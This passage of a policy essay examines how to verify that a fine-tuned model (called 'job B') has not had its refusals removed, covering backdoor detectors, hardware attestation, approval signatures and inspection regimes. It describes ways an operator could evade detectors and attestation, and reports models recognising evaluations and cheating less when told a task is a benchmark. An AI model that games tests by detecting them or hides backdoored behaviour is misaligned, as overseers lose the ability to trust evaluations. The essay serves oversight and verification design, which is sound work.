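These were small models, mostly with about 360 million weights, trained to agree with wrong answers about capital cities. An operator who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar added the method's score as a penalty during training, the backdoor still worked every time, but the method named the wrong token in all eight models. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models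 perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Of the surveyed methods that run the model, the best found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

Some newer methods get the model to reveal its own training. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an add-on similar to the one in *Introspection Adapters*. Without the trigger, the add-on identified hidden topics far better than asking the model 20 questions, and about as well as asking those questions with the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of the suspect model a little further on a fixed set of examples, which can make a hidden behaviour appear without its trigger. This method has worked in controlled settings, and the paper calls for comparisons with other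 auditing methods.

### Models that recognise tests

An operator could also train the model to behave unsafely only when a request doesn't look like a test. A tester then couldn't trigger the unsafe behaviour by accident, because the model would respond safely to any request that looked like a test. This would once have been hard to train, but current models often recognise tests without being trained to.

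The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warned in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

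Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Recognising a test may also affect refusals differently from cheating.

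Testers have already had to discount good results for this reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found no serious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider its results much evidence either way, according to the model's safety documentation, which Ivanov quotes in *igor ivanov s shortform*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models do.

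Discarding every run in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test isn't enough, because a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* studied models trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers edited the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, the difference in behaviour shrank to 7 percentage points in one model but was still 65 points in another. Simple detectors applied to the models' internal activity could still distinguish tests from real use better than chance, scoring 0.81 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

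Making tests resemble real use, for example by building them from requests that users really sent, works against a model that detects signs of a test, but not against one that misbehaves only when given a password.

### Using the training record to aim the tests

A process certificate can give the tester some idea of the condition. In the BadMagic dataset, all 313 compliant answers to harmful requests follow a request containing the trigger word, and none of the 313 refusals does. A program that looks for words separating the two groups would find it immediately. The tester can then add the word to a new dangerous request, with a 95 per cent chance of exposing the model on the first try. Egler and colleagues' auditor benefited in the same way when it could both read the data and adapt its tests.

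A careful reviewer would have stopped that job anyway, because the dataset contains openly harmful answers. The record is more useful when every example looks harmless. Suppose job A's 1,000 examples contain 20,000 different words and 100,000 two-word phrases. A tester could put each word and phrase into three dangerous requests and read the first ten tokens of each answer, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal. The 360,000 tests would produce 3.6 million tokens and take about five hours on one GPU at the speed used earlier. This search wouldn't find a condition based on subject or style, but the tester could use the same dataset to choose subjects and styles to try.

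The certificate also blocks most of the evasions that defeated model diffing. Replaying the recorded training would produce the hidden units in their original order and without any signature check written directly into the weights, so the digest of a model altered in either way wouldn't match. The penalties that hid the whales and defeated Khilar's method would have to appear in the recorded loss function, where a reviewer could ask what they were for. If the verifier also supplies the random number for the seed, the training data becomes the operator's main remaining way to evade the check. Kaneko's proof then becomes useful to the defender, because the examples it assumes the defender has are in the operator's dataset, although someone still has to identify them.

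A verifier with the data and code can also train its own control models. It could remove the examples it finds suspicious, run the job again and compare the two models on the same dangerous requests. It could also train five clean versions of job A to provide the averages that Khilar's method needs. Each extra run takes about a minute for a job this small.

Testing, in turn, catches some problems that checking the training record misses. If harmless-looking data weaken refusals across the board, a plain refusal benchmark will show it. The benchmark will also show the effect of a falsified training step that a sampled replay missed, provided the step removed refusals in general and not only under a certain condition.

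Neither the record nor the comparison would reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. The fine-tuning data wouldn't contain its trigger, subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones would cancel it out, and the controls would inherit it. An operator that trained the base model itself could therefore plant a backdoor there and pass every check on job A without falsifying anything, unless the verifier also has a record of the base model's training.

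## What if the operator also controls the approvals and the serving system?

Suppose job A has passed every check. The operator trained a trustworthy base model on the listed medical data, the resulting model refuses what it should, and its digest, 51aa, is on the approved list. A hospital uses the model through a serving program, which loads the weights, adds standing instructions, passes in requests and returns answers. Whoever controls that program can change how the model behaves without altering the approved file.

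| Change after certification | What the serving attestation has to cover |
|---|---|
| The program applies an adapter | Every adapter in use, or the fact that there are none |
| The program alters the model's calculations or answers | The program's own code |
| The operator replaces the instructions | The system prompt, or the limits within which it may vary |
| The operator removes a filter | The filter, and evidence that all requests and answers pass through it |

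In all four cases the weights still hash to 51aa. The serving code gives the operator the most freedom. It could weaken refusals by altering the model's hidden states, as Wang and colleagues did for their forecasts. It could also discard refusals and resend the request. If a model complies with a request 1 per cent of the time, a program that tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting an answer.

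Filters are awkward to attest because they often run on a different machine from the model. One solution is for the model's TEE to accept only requests signed by the filter's TEE. The operator then can't switch the filter off without changing the serving program, which would change the attestation.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the TEE runs the same code and weights in deployment as in the evaluation. If the evaluation tests refusals, the instructions, adapters and filters should match too.

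None of this affects a machine that never attests. The operator could serve job A's model on 100 attested machines and job B's on one unattested machine, and every certificate would still be true. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every copy of a deployed model critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the verifier has to know about every copy.

A certificate therefore restrains the operator only where something blocks uncertified weights. The chip could refuse to run them, or the people who receive the answers could reject any that came from them. For example, a ministry could set its software to accept only answers signed by a TEE running a listed model. An operator who wanted to use job B's model for the ministry's work would then need the ministry's help. This check fails if the operator runs the ministry's computers or wants the answers for itself.

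### Recording a workload and enforcing a rule

Petrie and colleagues propose a device that puts a second processor between each AI chip and the outside world, to record the chip's work or enforce rules on it. When recording, the processor signs "receipts" for what data the chip processed and how. A verifier can inspect the receipts later, or the device can combine them into a short statement that reveals less. When enforcing, the processor blocks any work that would break a rule, such as loading a model that lacks a required safeguard.

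Enforcing rules takes stronger hardware than recording activity. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that recording needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows traces if anyone has opened it. That deters an operator who wants to avoid being caught, but one who doesn't mind can break the enclosure and carry on. A device that enforces rules must therefore permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets past it. Someone attempting a coup, the threat Forethought describes, may not mind being caught if the coup will be over before anyone can respond.

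Records can also arrive too late. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators could keep logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aeroplane's black box, or release them to regulators after a delay that protects new trade secrets. Either approach would help an inquiry establish who ran job B's model, but would not stop the model while it was running.

Binding commitments are a middle course in which the owner of the chips chooses a set of rules and locks the chips to it for a fixed time. Even the owner can't remove the rules during that time, and other parties can verify the lock. For example, a company's board could commit its serving machines to loading only listed models for a year. A chief executive who later wanted to load job B's model would have to wait or break the hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing such commitments well before they expire, so that a failure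 to renew gives others some warning.

A regulator could also require chips to hold a licence that expires. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable remote off switch, because a chip's owner can block a shutdown message but can't forge a new licence. Petrie and Aarne combine licences with records, so that the issuer renews a chip's licence only after seeing evidence that its earlier work followed the rules. They think a firmware update might make this possible on existing chips. However, attackers have bypassed similar firmware checks by disturbing a chip's voltage while it verifies a signature.

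As with expiring certificates, a shorter licence would stop job B's model sooner. But a one-week licence also lets the issuer shut down every machine within a week for any reason.

Strong enforcement isn't available yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, if manufacturers built the device into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace the older ones used for the most advanced AI. Adding it to existing chips would be quicker but easier to undo.

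### A developer that signs its own list

Even perfect enforcement doesn't constrain an operator that decides what the rules allow. A developer that signs its own list of approved models can add e0c4, the digest of job B's model. The machines will then load the model, and the attestation will correctly show that it is approved. Petrie and colleagues see the same danger in international rules, which individual states could undermine if they could grant themselves permissions.

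The developer might not have to lie about what e0c4 is, because there are good reasons to keep a model that doesn't refuse. A tester checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model declines to answer. Researchers who build filters need examples of the answers the filters should catch. Automated auditors may also need to refuse less, given the trouble Egler and colleagues had with Claude Opus 4.

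Most developers also already have models that don't refuse. If a developer adds refusals after pre-training, it makes every model that refuses from an earlier checkpoint that didn't. An operator who can load that checkpoint may have little need for job B.

A ban on all models without refusals would therefore stop useful safety work, while an unlimited exemption would let job B through. The list could instead give these models a restricted kind of entry:

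1. Purpose. The entry names the test, and the machine loads the model only together with that test's attested code. If the code sends fixed questions and releases only a score, nobody can use the model for anything else. This is too restrictive for a person who needs to question the model freely. In that case hardware can't enforce the purpose. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a device that helps find weaknesses in software can't know whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them.
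2. Access. Two people from different departments have to start each session, on named machines with no connection to outside networks. A limit on the number of chips helps, but less than one might expect. At the GPU speed measured in *Attestable Audits*, eight GPUs running a small model would produce about 140 million tokens a day.
3. Logging. The machine records every request and answer, and sends a hash of the log to someone outside the company, so that the developer can't rewrite it later.
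4. Deletion. The entry expires after, say, 30 days, and the developer destroys the model. Deleting one file doesn't show that there are no others. If only certain chips could ever decrypt the weights, destroying the keys is better evidence.

Deleting the model achieves little on its own, because job B takes about a minute to repeat. An operator who has kept the base weights and training examples can delete the model every evening and remake it every morning, so the rules have to cover making these models as well as keeping them.

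A sceptic might reply that a developer needs few or no such models. A model used in a biology test must answer biology questions, but it can still refuse to help with a coup. Outside evaluators could make the model inside a TEE and destroy it when the test ends. The developer could also mix examples of refusal into pre-training, so that even early checkpoints have been trained on some.

This reply is persuasive about models that developers keep for convenience, since hundreds of employees have little reason to have a model that refuses nothing. It is less persuasive about tests of the worst a model could do, because any remaining refusals might hide an ability. A reasonable rule would require the developer to justify each refusal it removes, and would treat refusals to help seize power as the hardest to justify removing. But even with a narrow exemption, somebody other than the developer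 must check that the model fits it.

### Who should sign?

Whoever can approve models can also withhold approval, so each arrangement that restrains the developer gives power to someone else.

| Who approves | What this prevents | What power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Accidents, and staff acting without permission | Its leaders can approve any model |
| Several signatories | One leader approving a model alone | A large enough group can approve or block any model |
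| An outside auditor | Approvals that only insiders have examined | The auditor can delay a product and may learn trade secrets |
| The developer, with a public log | Secret approvals | The public can object, but can't stop an approval |
| A government body | A company approving models for its own ends | The government can shut down a company's models and approve its own |

If approval takes k signatures out of n, an operator needs k accomplices to approve job B's model, and any n − k + 1 signatories can block a model by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures therefore makes approval harder but blocking easier. With three signatures required out of five, it takes three people to approve a model and three to block one. If all five are required, any one of them can block a model.

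One way to soften this is to require more signatures for some decisions than for others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign a change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, but a majority can extend it. One state can then block a change, but it can't shut everything down by refusing to renew the existing rules. A company could likewise require every approver's signature to add a model to the list, but only a majority to keep the existing list in force.

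These numbers offer little protection if the signatories aren't independent. Five executives whom the same person can dismiss may amount to one signatory. The signatories may also be able to change the approval rules. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could alter the rules for accepting later updates. A group that must be unanimous to approve job B's model might be able to lower the requirement to one signature by majority vote. Changing who signs, or how many must sign, should therefore be at least as hard as approving the most dangerous model.

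The chief executive has less control over an outside auditor, and the auditor doesn't need to see the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. The auditor should therefore be able to publish its reasons for leaving, and ideally someone other than the company should appoint it.

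If machines refuse to load models whose approvals aren't in a public log, the operator can't approve job B's model in secret. The log alone doesn't prevent any approval. Outsiders still can't tell from the hash e0c4 what the model does, so each entry should also give the signers, the reason and any exemption. A sudden run of exemptions for "safety testing" on hundreds of machines would be worth asking about.

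Baker and colleagues describe a version of this for licences between states. A small, known set of the operator's own chips grants the licences. The verifier monitors everything that passes in and out of those chips, so it sees every licence, but it can't veto any. This suits cases where the operator doesn't trust the verifier with an off switch. Showing a licence proves that it exists, but Petrie and colleagues warn that it is much harder to prove that nobody has issued one, so the monitoring is essential.

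A government body could restrain a company's leaders, but may be the more dangerous party in a country whose leader wants to stay in office illegally. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over how people use the chips. They suggest a "baseline ruleset" that permits some safe work whatever the authorities decide, and compare it to a bill of rights. This would protect a hospital that uses an old, harmless model, but it wouldn't stop the government from approving job B's model for itself. To prevent that, a court, a legislature's own auditor or another country would also have to sign the approval.

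The developer and an outside auditor could both sign each ordinary approval, and every approval could go in a public log. A model that doesn't refuse to help seize power would also need a signature from someone whom neither the company's leaders nor the head of government can dismiss. Getting that signature would be slow, but few models should need it.

### Would an international inspection notice job B?

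Baker and colleagues divide the work of an inspection regime into four parts. The verifier has to check that:

1. the operator produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims;
2. those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
3. the operator hasn't used its known data centres for large undeclared jobs;
4. the operator has no hidden data centres.

The first part corresponds to a process certificate and the second to a property certificate. The two are separate because an operator can cheat in two ways. It can lie about what it did, or tell the truth and hope the verifier doesn't notice the violation. An accurate certificate for job B passes the first check and should fail the second. The regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible cheat will exploit that part.

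The researchers limit their scope to computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the bottom of that range, 2,000 chips running for two months would use 2.88 million GPU-hours. Job A or B takes little more than a minute on one GPU, which is less than a hundred-millionth of that total. A much larger fine-tune, using 64 chips for a week, would need only 10,752 GPU-hours, or about 0.4 per cent. A 1 per cent error in the verifier's estimate of total computing could hide two fine-tunes of that size.

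Hiding the fine-tune inside a large declared run wouldn't necessarily bring it into scope either. Baker and colleagues say their methods should be able to verify a rule covering 90 per cent of an advanced model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because an operator could break the stricter rule using very little computing power. Job B's 1,000 examples would be 0.1 per cent of a million-example dataset. However, one reason they give for inspecting a model's history is to learn whether someone had fine-tuned its safeguards away.

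Baker and colleagues accept this limit partly to avoid intruding on small users, and the regime is still of some use against job B. A usurper who wants AI to replace thousands of officials has to run the model, and running it on thousands of chips for months would be in scope even though the training wasn't. The operator would have to either declare the model and submit it for testing or hide a very large amount of computing. The testing would still have to find any secret condition, and Baker and colleagues concede that an advanced model may not need to run at such a scale to be dangerous.

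A small deployment would be harder to catch with most of Baker and colleagues' methods. Power meters and similar sensors aren't precise enough. Whistleblowers are a good defence against plans that need many people, but one engineer can run job B. Baker and colleagues think two methods might work: security features built into the chips, and devices that read the traffic between them. These could check that a model's weights exist only as encrypted copies, which only monitored chips can decrypt, and that the verifier knows about every use.

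This would also help with the training, because the operator needs the base weights to run job B. If those weights have never left the monitored chips, the operator has to fine-tune them there, where the device can record or block the job, rather than on a few computers in an office. But the protection must start when the developer first trains the base model, because a single unencrypted copy defeats it.

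Petrie and colleagues aren't very worried about some models leaving the monitored chips. They expect further training elsewhere to add no more ability than about ten times as much computing would, so a regulator could allow for it by setting lower limits. That may be right for a limit on ability, but it doesn't protect refusals, because no sensible safety margin on computing would exclude a fine-tune as small as job B.

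### What American companies have agreed to

The most prominent current arrangement, an accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, is much less demanding. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord's text appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

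On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim for the board committees to have met by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

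The published commitments require companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", which could reasonably include a model like job B's. But they don't mention internal fine-tunes, and nothing in their wording clearly forbids a company from applying its controls only to the models it plans to release. The forthcoming minimum standards may settle this, if the companies publish them.

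The auditor's task is also narrower than approving models. It assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company designs those controls. If they don't require anyone to register a fine-tune before running it, an auditor could find that they work as intended while job B's model is running. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, but it doesn't mention executives who retrain a model to obey them.

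The accord could still be a useful start, because an outside auditor and an independent board committee are among those who might sign an approved list. They would also need the power to inspect a register of fine-tunes, check it against what the machines have loaded, and refuse an exemption. The register would have to cover every fine-tune that staff can run, including those never meant for release.
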